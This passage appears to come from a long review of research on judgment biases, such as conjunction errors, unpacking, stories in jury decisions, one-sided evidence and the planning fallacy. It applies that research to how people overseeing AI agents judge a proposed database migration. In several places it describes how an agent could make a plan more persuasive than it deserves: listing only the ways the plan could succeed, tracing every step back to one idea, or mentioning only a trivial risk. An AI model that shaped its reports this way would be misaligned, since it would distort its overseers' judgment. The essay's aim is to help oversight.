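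Suppose an overseer feels 6 units of support for the migration succeeding and 4 for it failing, and so judges the probability of success to be 0.60. If the agent adds that it could use either the supplier's tool or its own script, support for success might rise to 8 and the judged probability to 0.67. If a colleague instead mentions that the records could be corrupted, the copying could overrun or an application could refuse to connect, support for failure might rise to 6 and the judged probability of success would fall to 0.50. The overseer's estimate can change in these ways even if the migration stays the same. An agent that lists only the ways its plan could succeed would therefore have an advantage, even if everything it wrote was true.

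Unpacking is different from adding a required step, because a flood "from an earthquake or any other cause" includes every flood. But the two can have a similar psychological effect if the narrower description reminds people of a possible cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggested something like this for the flood forecast, since the students might not have thought of an earthquake on their own.

Unpacking can leave an estimate unchanged or even lower it. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples of an event made no difference, and naming atypical examples lowered its judged probability. Support theory in its original form cannot explain this. In an earlier experiment with the same pattern, students thought death from "asthma, the flu or some other natural cause" less likely than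 death from "a natural cause". They seem to have judged the whole category by the weak examples they were given. A plan that lists several far-fetched fallbacks could therefore look worse than one that lists none, even though the fallbacks can only help.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

Most of the argument about conjunction errors concerns the Linda problem, also from Tversky and Kahneman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. In one version, 85% of 142 students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. When the description was only "a 31-year-old woman", almost nobody made the error. Feminism fits Linda's character but doesn't explain why she would work in a bank, whereas the event added in the forecasts explains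 the outcome. An objection to the Linda problem may therefore not apply to the forecasts, so each objection needs checking separately.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people who break the conjunction rule are giving a sensible answer to a different question. In ordinary language, "probable" can mean plausible or credible. Linda's description is irrelevant to the mathematical question, since the conjunction rule holds whatever she is like. But listeners assume that a speaker has a reason for telling them things, so they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description useful. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the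 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical explanation.

This is a strong objection to the Linda problem, and it also applies to the murder problem, which gives a detailed portrait of John P. and asks for a ranking by probability. It is much weaker against the forecasts, which included no character sketch that respondents might assume was relevant and asked for percentages on a scale from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more". A professional forecaster who ticks 0.5% on such a scale is probably not rating how good the story is. The health survey that asked for percentages avoided the word "probable", and most students still made the error.

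The word "and" is also ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting everyone who is either one. If people read "bank tellers and feminists" this way, they should give a higher number for that group than for bank tellers alone. This objection could apply to the Polish and oil forecasts, which both contain "and", though it is a strained reading of a sentence about an invasion and a diplomatic crisis. It does not apply to the flood question, which describes an earthquake "causing" a flood, or to the one about John P., who kills his employee "to prevent" him from talking.

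Hertwig and Kahneman tested the ambiguity together in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on an experiment before they see the results. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter, and the work was published as *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig had earlier asked students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted various descriptions. The averages were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", so the effect disappeared with the clearer wording. For the joint experiments, he proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which should rule out the party-invitation reading. Kahneman predicted that people would still give higher numbers for the combination.

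They used Linda and a second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, who seems likely to be an artist and unlikely to be a Republican. A different group judged each description. In the first and third experiments, participants also judged unrelated descriptions (fillers), such as "high school teachers". Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study without fillers on 1,032 people after registering their plans. The figures are average estimates of how many out of 100 people like Linda or James fit each description.

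| Study | Linda: bank tellers | Linda: "and" | Linda: "and are" | James: Republicans | James: "and" | James: "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, one filler | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| 2001, no fillers | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| 2001, five fillers | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| 2021, no fillers | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

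The 2001 results did not fully match either side's predictions. With fillers, Linda produced the effect every time, whether or not the clearer phrase was used. Without fillers, the effect disappeared under the clearer phrase, as Hertwig had predicted. Kahneman suggested that people who judge a single item think about it more analytically, while fillers encourage them to compare overall impressions. That would have implied that an overseer reading only one plan is less prone to the effect. But the 2021 study also had no fillers, and its much larger groups gave nearly twice as high a figure for Linda under either wording. The ambiguity of "and" now looks like a poor explanation of the Linda result.

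The James problem, however, showed no effect in the first experiment or in 2021, when the estimates for the combination were slightly lower than for Republicans alone. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the 2021 study as the only replication of the collaboration and its outcome as mixed. The effect occurs in some problems but not in others that look much the same, so it may not benefit every detailed plan. Neither study included a causal forecast.

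Another of Hertwig's objections does apply to the forecasts. He calls designs with separate groups "strange animals" because the groups may be making different comparisons. He cites a paper by Michael Birnbaum on how to use such a design to show that 9 is greater than 221. Hertwig noticed that adding five fillers lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but left the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" almost unchanged, so the effect reappeared because the simple estimate had fallen. The forecasters may also have judged the suspension alone against a different background from the suspension with the invasion. Percentages reduce this problem, because 0.47% means the same to everyone and "large" does not, but they don't remove it. The problem matters more for conclusions about irrationality than for conclusions about approval, because a different comparison could explain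 why a detailed plan gets higher estimates without changing the fact that it gets them.

The review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* covers three decades of attempts to stop participants from misunderstanding the question. Researchers have added "bank teller and not a feminist" to the list of options so that participants don't read "bank teller" that way. They have also offered real money on future events and reminded people that both events must happen for the bet to pay. Each precaution reduced errors, but they remained common. The review concludes that a suitable problem can still produce them in more than half of judgments. Tversky and Kahneman's work with doctors also suggests that misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the errors. In 91% of direct comparisons, internists ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely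 symptom alone. When asked how they had understood a single symptom, 60 of 62 said they had taken it to be one of several the patient might have.

### Noise or evidence?

It is possible to accept that people make these errors and deny that they reason by impressions or stories. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow probability theory but have unreliable memories. To estimate how often an event happens, a person counts the remembered episodes that contain it, and misreads each episode with some small probability d. If the true proportion is P(A), the average estimate will be

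P(A) + d − 2d × P(A).

Estimates of low probabilities come out too high, and estimates of high ones too low. The same formula explains the results on unpacking. When someone judges n separate possibilities, the noise enters n times, so their estimates add up to (n − 1)d more than their estimate for the whole. With four possible causes of failure and d at 0.05, the excess would be 0.15. Costello and Watts support the model with combinations of estimates in which the noise should cancel out. For two events, the sum of the estimates for A and for B, minus the estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B", should average zero. In their experiments it was very close to zero, which is hard to explain if people ignore probability theory.

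Noise can produce conjunction errors when the pair is nearly as probable as one of its parts, because random variation will sometimes give the pair the higher estimate. That may account for some of the 29% who made the error about Mr F. and Mr G., and for some of the extra errors when both facts concerned Mr F. Noise cannot account for the forecasts, because it never reverses the order of the averages or the geometric means as long as d is below one half and is the same for both events, as Costello and Watts assume. With d at 0.1, for example, an event with a probability of 0.30 gets an average estimate of 0.34, and a narrower event with a probability of 0.25 gets 0.30. If people misread combinations more often than single events, very improbable combinations could get higher average estimates, but that is an additional assumption.

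Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and their colleagues have a different explanation, described in the review. They argue that people mistake how strongly the evidence supports a claim for how probable the claim is. The two often go together, so Tentori's group looked for cases where the better-supported claim is the less probable one. In one case, O. has a degree in violin performance, and participants chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Almost everyone owns an umbrella, so O. is more likely to own one than to give music lessons, but the violin degree supports the music lessons. Of the people who made a conjunction error, 83% chose the statement with the music lessons.

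In a second problem, which gave no description of M., participants judged whether M. was Swiss, was Swiss and could ski, or was Swiss and had a driving licence. They thought a Swiss person was more likely to have a licence than to ski, but 79% of the errors were for skiing. These results are hard to explain by noise, by averaging, or by the theory about reliable sources that Jarvstad and Hahn tested, because all three predict more errors for the more likely addition.

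This explanation applies to the causal cases, but the judgments are still wrong. A heart attack is evidence that a man is over 55, and a suspension of relations would be evidence that something like an invasion had happened. The support could come from a correlation as well as from a cause, so the word "causal" in the hypothesis may be narrower than it needs to be. People also seem to be rather good at judging support. In one experiment, students at University College London judged 56 arguments about things such as whether a male student was likely to own a games console. Their judgments of how much the evidence mattered were more accurate than their judgments of probability, and more consistent when they repeated the task about a week later. The judgments about evidence also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgments.

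An experiment on plans could easily separate the two kinds of added detail. One version of the migration plan could include an extra step that is almost certain to work but has no bearing on the goal, such as saving a copy of the agent's notes. Another could include a step that is less certain to work but fits the goal closely, such as rehearsing the whole move on a duplicate database on Friday. If the added step must succeed for the plan to succeed, and it doesn't change the chances of the other six, the rehearsal lowers the probability that the whole plan succeeds more than saving the notes does. If Tentori and her colleagues are right, the rehearsal is also more likely to raise an overseer's confidence.

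## Why does a coherent story convince people?

An overseer who follows a coherent story about how a database migration will work has to picture it working. Picturing or explaining an outcome alone often makes it seem more likely, even to people who know it is hypothetical.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the effect did not appear in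 their predictions of the team's record.

Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but explaining it made no further difference. This is some evidence against the hypothesis about causal narratives, because if imagining success is enough, a vivid description of the finished migration might raise an overseer's confidence as much as a careful account of how each step leads to the next.

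Explanations can still have large effects. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, analysed the answers of 307 students who had read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the information showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why risk-taking might make no difference. Another group explained two of these possibilities, one after the other. All the students then estimated the true correlation between risk-taking and success and rated their confidence from 1 to 13.

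| What the students explained | Estimated correlation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 7.6 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 0.65 | 8.3 |
| Why risk-taking makes no difference | 0.29 | 8.0 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | −0.17 | 7.4 |
| Two of these in turn | 0.26 to 0.33 | 7.6 to 8.3 |

The estimates changed a lot, but the differences in confidence were not significant. An overseer whose estimate had shifted from 0.60 to 0.75 might therefore feel as sure of the new figure as they would have been of the old one, and see no sign that the account had influenced them.

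The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily reasons for it come to mind, and people who have just explained an outcome have several reasons ready. Derek Koehler proposed a slightly different explanation in his review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To explain a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes what evidence they look for and how they interpret it, and leads them to neglect the alternatives. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it. Reading a plan could be such a task, since the description of step 5 assumes that steps 1 to 4 have worked.

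The estimates of students who explained two possibilities support the idea that neglected alternatives are the problem. Students who explained both why risk-takers do better and why risk-taking makes no difference would have estimated about 0.47 if they had averaged the two. They estimated 0.26 or 0.27, depending on which explanation came first, which is close to the estimate of students who had explained nothing. Hirt and Markman think that the second explanation prompted them to consider further possibilities. So for an overseer who has followed the account of a successful weekend, it might be enough to explain how the migration could finish on Tuesday, as long as that seemed plausible, without having to imagine a disaster.

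Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to imagine. An overseer who tries and fails to picture a highly technical plan working might therefore trust it less than before. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it, so imagining an event can affect decisions as well as estimates of likelihood.

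### The stories jurors construct

A jury hears evidence in pieces, often out of order and with gaps. According to the story model, proposed by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors make sense of the evidence by building a story in which motives and causes connect the events, then choose the verdict that best fits the story. In early studies, jurors who chose different verdicts had different stories in mind, but they might have chosen the verdict first and made up the story to justify it.

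In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), Pennington and Hastie tested whether stories change verdicts. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of evidence for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Each side's evidence came either in the order the events happened (story order) or in the order the witnesses gave it at the trial (witness order). The students chose between murder and not guilty. The table gives the percentage who chose murder.

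| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same 100 sentences, but the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. The article *Jury Decision Making* points out that it is usually impossible to know whether a jury reached the right verdict. That matters less here, because the order of the sentences was not evidence of the defendant's guilt or innocence.

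This experiment is closer to the hypothesis than the forecasts about Poland are, because it changes only the presentation. However, the plain list of migration steps is already in chronological order, so it should have most of the connected version's advantage. The experiment suggests that an overseer would trust either version more than a plan that scattered the same steps among notes on different files and teams. It is weaker evidence that connecting the steps in prose would increase trust further.

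In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), Hastie and Pennington say jurors are confident in a story when it accounts for most of the evidence, is coherent, and is the only good story available. They call a story coherent if it is consistent, plausible and complete. Coherence therefore depends partly on what the juror already knows about the world, not only on how well the parts of the story fit together. They speculate that many African Americans found it more plausible than white Americans did that the police had planted evidence against Simpson, because they had more experience of police racism. An engineer who has seen a migration tool corrupt records may likewise find a plan implausible that a manager finds convincing.

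The Simpson trial also shows how detail can backfire. The prosecution committed early to a detailed story of the police investigation, and the defence then found many small inconsistencies between the investigators' descriptions of their work. An overseer who wants the database moved by Monday has less reason to look for such inconsistencies than Simpson's lawyers did.

One result from the murder experiment does not fit the model well. The model implies that jurors should be less confident when two good stories compete, but the students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, although they took it as a sign that the strength of the alternative story matters. Another possibility is that people feel surer of any judgment when the evidence is easy to follow. If so, a clearly written plan would make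 overseers more confident in either approving or rejecting it.

Stories may affect memory too. In another of Pennington and Hastie's studies, mock jurors were more likely to say they recognised sentences that belonged to the story behind their verdict, including sentences they had never heard. Similarly, an overseer who approved the migration could later remember a test of the backup that the plan never mentioned.

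Hastie and Pennington warn trial judges in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that jurors give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility, and too little to the credibility of the sources and the strength of each inference. Judges may do somewhat better. Hastie and Pennington watched four of them consider two of the trials. The judges also constructed stories, but they spent much more time on credibility and on the links between evidence and conclusions. Four judges are too few to show that expertise protects people from this mistake, but the things they focused on are the right ones to examine in a plan.

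A good story can also distract people from other questions they have to answer. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a study in which 20 students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story of what had happened. Only one fully considered every condition in the judge's instructions, although the students had them in front of them when they reached their verdicts. An overseer absorbed in whether the migration will work might forget to ask where the agent will leave the temporary copies of customers' details.

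### Hearing one side

An agent's plan usually includes only the arguments in its favour. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, studied how well people allow for the missing side. Students read the background to six legal cases and predicted how many of 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff. Some also read one side's arguments, and others read both sides'. The arguments added no facts to the background and were easy to anticipate. The experimenters repeatedly told the students with partial information that the jurors had heard both sides.

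Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who read both predicted 11.3. In another experiment, actors playing lawyers delivered longer arguments on video, and the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about 3 votes to about 5. The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is when an overseer would most need to hear the other side.

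The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Students who had heard one side gave slightly narrower ranges (10.4 votes) than students who had heard both (11.1 votes). Their ranges should have been wider, because they also had to guess at the other side's arguments. The difference is less than one vote, so the shift in the estimate is a greater danger than the small increase in confidence.

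Most people seem to know that they should be less confident when they have seen only one side. In a later experiment, 60% of the students who were asked said that they would be more confident if they had seen both sides. Half of the 149 students also had to rate the strength of the missing arguments before making their predictions. Doing so reduced the gap between the predictions of students who had read opposite sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker than the ones they had read, so the students who didn't have to rate them had probably not thought about the opposing side at all. Brenner and colleagues suggest that writing out the opponent's arguments, much as Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people do, might reduce the bias further.

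In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, people became more confident in their predictions as they received more information, but their accuracy hardly changed. The added information generally agreed with what they already had. In other studies, conflicting information, such as a baseball team's good pitching and poor hitting, generally made people widen the ranges they predicted. A longer plan is usually like Oskamp's case, because an agent has no reason to include details that conflict with its proposal.

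Adding a section on risks may not solve this, because a weak objection can be worse than none. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports four experiments in which hearing a weak case for one side often made people more confident in the other. This was more likely when the first case they heard was strong. Hastie notes that a weak defence story can therefore lead to more convictions than no defence story.

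If a determined critic has searched a plan for problems and found only a trivial one, the plan is probably good, and it can be reasonable to feel reassured. But an agent proposing its own plan chooses which risks to list. If the agent mentions only that staff will have to log in again on Monday after a migration, the overseer learns almost nothing about the serious risks but may still feel reassured.

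### Becoming absorbed in a story

People absorbed in a novel may be slow to notice that one of its claims is false, just as they may not notice someone entering the room. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this absorption "transportation" and describe it as a combination of attention, mental imagery and feeling. They measure it with 15 questions, such as whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds wandered.

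In their first experiment, 97 students read a nine-page true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a young girl to death in a shopping mall. The students then answered two questions about how often such stabbings happen. The more absorbed half gave answers that implied more violence, averaging 11.35 compared with 10.26. This is a moderate gap, about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and the effects on other beliefs were less reliable. Half of the students had been told that the story was fiction, but they were just as absorbed as the rest and generally drew the same conclusions. People may likewise find a plan just as convincing when they know that the events it describes have not happened.

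The first experiment shows only a correlation, so people who already thought the world was violent might have found the story more absorbing. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs several weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with a different story, they gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed, and these readers' beliefs moved less towards the story.

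In another of their experiments, which is more relevant to reviewing, 69 students read the murder story, then went back and circled anything that seemed false or did not make sense. The more absorbed readers circled 4.1 passages on average, and the less absorbed readers circled 10.5. Absorption may have made readers less critical, but noticing problems might also have made it harder for them to become absorbed. To reduce absorption, the experimenters had told some students to look for words too difficult for a ten-year-old, but several said they got caught up in the story and forgot. Telling reviewers to "read the plan critically" might fail in the same way if the plan were equally gripping.

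Most plans are not stories. Green and Brock expected transportation to be less common with texts that argue a case than with stories, and gave an important role to readers' attachment to the characters. The database plan has no characters to worry about and little to stir emotion. According to Fitzgerald's *Narrative persuasion*, later research on transportation has mainly concerned attitudes and beliefs about health, social issues and consumer products. Green and Appel (2024) also review effects on behaviour. A story may make people more favourable towards a product without changing their estimate of whether it will work.

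### Simple explanations

Adding causes to an account does not always make it more convincing. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) reports the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's finding that people preferred explanations with one cause to explanations with several, even when the latter were more probable. For example, suppose a patient's symptoms could come from one rare disease, which affects 1 person in 10,000, or from two common and unrelated diseases, which each affect 1 person in 50. Both common diseases together affect 1 person in 2,500, so the pair is four times as likely if either explanation would account for the symptoms equally well, but many people would still choose the single disease.

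This seems to conflict with the conjunction errors, in which people favoured the longer description. But Lombrozo's participants were explaining something that had already happened, while the forecasters in Istanbul were judging whether something would happen, which is closer to an overseer's task. The number of causes also differs from the number of steps or words. A twelve-step plan whose steps all depend on the old system's log of changes might seem simpler than a six-step plan that uses a different tool for each step.

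If people like this kind of simplicity, an agent could make a plan more convincing by tracing every step back to one idea. The plan would then be no more reliable than that idea, but overseers might still favour it over a clumsier plan with independent fallbacks.

Repetition may also make a story more convincing. Weld and Bansal cite evidence that an explanation raises belief more when it follows the same pattern as earlier ones. An agent that justifies every plan in the same way could therefore become more persuasive with use, regardless of how well its plans work.

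### Reading someone else's explanation

The research on one-sided evidence should apply most directly to plans, because the students read short written arguments about unfamiliar cases, and the effect didn't depend on sympathetic characters or strong emotions. But the students were predicting other people's votes, and unlike an overseer, they couldn't ask questions or test a step. The story model should also apply to some extent, but jurors piece together a story about the past from scattered evidence, while an agent supplies a finished story about the future.

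The effects of explanation are harder to judge, because the students in those experiments wrote the explanations themselves. Weld and Bansal credit Koehler with showing that merely presenting an explanation makes a claim seem more likely, but his review covers tasks in which people generated explanations or imagined scenarios. However, Tešić and Hahn describe research in which providing an explanation increased confidence, so reading one may well be enough. If the effect depends on the reader's own effort, the most persuasive plan might be one that leaves out some of the causal links. An overseer would then have to work out why a tested backup makes the conversion safe, just as Hirt and Markman's students had to produce their own explanations.

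## Do people expect too much of plans, and what corrects it?

People who make their own plans supply every causal link themselves, and they usually underestimate how long the work will take. The planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979, is the tendency to believe that a project will go as planned despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Most of the research is about how long a task will take rather than whether it will succeed, but the two are closely related when a plan has a deadline. If an agent has 60 hours to move a database and the work takes 66, the migration has failed for anyone who needs the database by the deadline.

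### Predicted and actual finishing times

The most famous examples are construction projects. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to be ready early in 1963 and to cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. But people who promote such projects may give low estimates on purpose to win approval, so it is hard to tell which low estimates were honest mistakes.

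Student theses are less open to this suspicion. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) asked 37 psychology students who had nearly finished their honours theses to predict when they would submit them, and to give best-case and worst-case predictions as well.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
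| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the true delay was longer. The predictions were too early but still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77).

The worst-case predictions were less biased than the best estimates but no more accurate. The bias, which is the average error when early and late misses cancel out, fell from about 22 days to 7. The average size of a miss in either direction stayed at about 23 days, because some students' worst-case predictions were too pessimistic. In the same way, an overseer who takes 0.10 off every estimate will approve fewer bad plans and fewer good ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

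In a second study, students predicted when they would finish a piece of schoolwork they meant to do that week. On average they were 74% sure of finishing by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. The researchers told some students that they would check the predictions. These students were just as optimistic as the others, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the result.

### The smooth path

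Kahneman and Tversky distinguished between two ways of making a prediction. People can work out how this particular task will unfold, or they can look at how long similar tasks have taken. Buehler and colleagues think most people do the first, telling themselves a story in which they finish without trouble. Predicting from past projects is harder, partly because they all seem different from one another and partly because people explain away their earlier delays.

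Researchers recorded students thinking aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for doing the work, but only 3% were about what might go wrong and 1% about past problems. When the students explained why an earlier project had been late, they gave more temporary and more specific reasons than they gave for a friend's late project. For example, a student whose computer broke down last time may expect to finish on time because it now works, without considering what else could go wrong.

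These recordings show what the students were thinking about, but not that those thoughts made them optimistic. Students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past. Very few students mentioned it, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

Imagining problems doesn't seem to be enough to correct optimistic predictions either. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) had 81 students each write either a realistic, a best-case or a worst-case scenario for completing an assignment. The realistic scenarios were much like the best cases, with an average of 0.5 problems, compared with 0.1 in the best cases and 5.9 in the worst. Students who wrote a worst case said that they would miss the deadline by most of a day if events went that way. But when asked when they would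 actually finish, all three groups gave similar answers, on average about a day before the deadline or slightly earlier. Two thirds of the students finished later than they had predicted.

This is surprising, because imagining an election result had changed the predictions of Carroll's students. Newby-Clark and colleagues suggest that people feel they have more control over their own projects than over an election, so they assume they will overcome any obstacle. In another experiment, the researchers told students what kind of scenario to write about completing their tax returns. Those who wrote a plausible optimistic scenario predicted that they would finish 19 days early, while those who wrote an implausible one predicted 12. Plausibility made no significant difference among students who wrote pessimistic scenarios, who predicted 14 days early if the scenario was plausible and 16 if it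 was not.

### Planning in more detail

If people are optimistic because they concentrate on the plan, more planning could make their predictions worse. *Backward planning*, a study of whether people predict better when they work back from the goal, cites Buehler and Griffin (2003) for the view that basing a forecast on a step-by-step plan contributes to the bias. *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction* reports an experiment with 151 people in which those in the mindset of planning how to reach a goal expected to achieve their personal goals sooner than those in the mindset of weighing whether to pursue one. Most people's predictions are already too short, though a shorter prediction isn't always less accurate.

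Kruger and Evans (2004) found the opposite in "If you don't want to be late, enumerate". People who unpacked a task by listing its parts gave longer estimates, which were closer to the time the task took. As Moher explains in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, people may underestimate how long a task will take because they don't have all its steps in mind. The effect of listing follows from support theory, since the list brings overlooked parts to mind.

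Later tests suggest the effect is unreliable. In an online study, *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, Huang (2021) found no evidence that unpacking a to-do list reduced the bias. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance rather than from missing knowledge. In the migration, a network failure on Saturday is a matter of chance, but the overseer could find out how many records are damaged. Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate.

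The two sets of results may concern different kinds of detail. A plan describes a route to the goal, and following it in one's head makes success easy to imagine. A list of parts draws attention to how much work there is. For example, an overseer might guess that a migration will take 36 hours, then guess 4, 7, 14, 8, 9 and 6 hours for its six steps. These add up to 48 hours, 12 more than the first guess. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on comparing separate studies with different tasks. It also needs qualifying, because Newby-Clark's students described plenty of obstacles and didn't change their predictions.

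Unpacking may not lower estimates of success, even if it reliably lengthens time estimates. People can easily add up hours, but they seem to make too little allowance for extra steps when they judge the chance that everything will work, as with Bar-Hillel's gambles. An overseer could therefore read the list of migration steps, correctly decide that the job will take longer than expected, and still be too confident that the agent will complete it.

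### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Detailed scenarios can mislead professional forecasters too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for almost 20 years and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and distrust grand theories. The foxes usually made better forecasts.

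Tetlock also asked some experts to explore in detail whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should. The experts then gave probabilities to many combinations of events, such as a separatist election victory, a referendum result and an economic downturn. These added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes. Since only one of the possible futures can happen, a total of 158% is too high by at least 58 percentage points.

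Bryan Caplan notes in a review for Econlib (2006) that the foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and that it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. This is close to the hypothesis about plans, because a plan is a detailed scenario of change and a company would naturally choose an open-minded specialist to review it.

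Forcing the foxes' probabilities to add up to 100% again did not restore their original estimates, and Collins reports that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. The same could happen with a plan. Suppose an overseer gives a migration a 0.60 chance of success and a 0.40 chance of failure. After reading several detailed accounts of how it could succeed, the overseer raises the chance of success to 0.95 but leaves the chance of failure at 0.40. Scaling the total of 1.35 back to 1 gives success a probability of about 0.70, which is still 0.10 higher than the original estimate.

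### Comparison with similar projects

Reference-class forecasting predicts how a project will turn out from how similar past projects did. The forum post *Planning Fallacy* calls this a "fairly reliable way to fix the planning fallacy" and advises people to ignore whatever seems special about the present project.

Buehler and colleagues tested a milder version on 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. The computer recorded when they finished. One group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A second group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that could plausibly happen.

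| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss (days) | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra task | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling the past made little difference unless the students also linked it to the present task. Linking it removed the bias but did not reduce the average error. Even so, twice as many students in the linked group finished by the time they had promised. That is an improvement when finishing late is worse than finishing early, as it is for a company that will lose a day's sales if its database isn't ready on time.

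Strictly following the forum post's advice would have produced errors in the other direction. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but this time they finished nearly four days early. Perhaps their memories were wrong, or the earlier assignments had been longer.

Written records should be more useful than memories, and there is evidence that they can improve accuracy. Collins reports that simple rules predicting that the recent past would continue beat Tetlock's experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. The rules used the past data directly, whereas Buehler's students only had to keep the past in mind.

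A company that uses agents can keep such records. If 22 of its last 40 comparable migrations were complete by Monday, an overseer could start from a probability of 0.55 and move away from it only for a good reason. Deciding which migrations are comparable is the difficult part. Those that involved a much larger database or an older, weaker model might not be.

Friesdorf (2019) proposes having people recall how long past tasks took relative to their predictions. This could help when projects vary in size. If an agent's migrations usually take 1.6 times as long as its plans estimate, then a migration planned for 41 hours will probably take about 66.

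### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, the people responsible for a plan imagine that it has already failed and write down why. This is attractive because it gives everyone permission to criticise, and because people may find reasons for a failure more easily when they assume it has happened.

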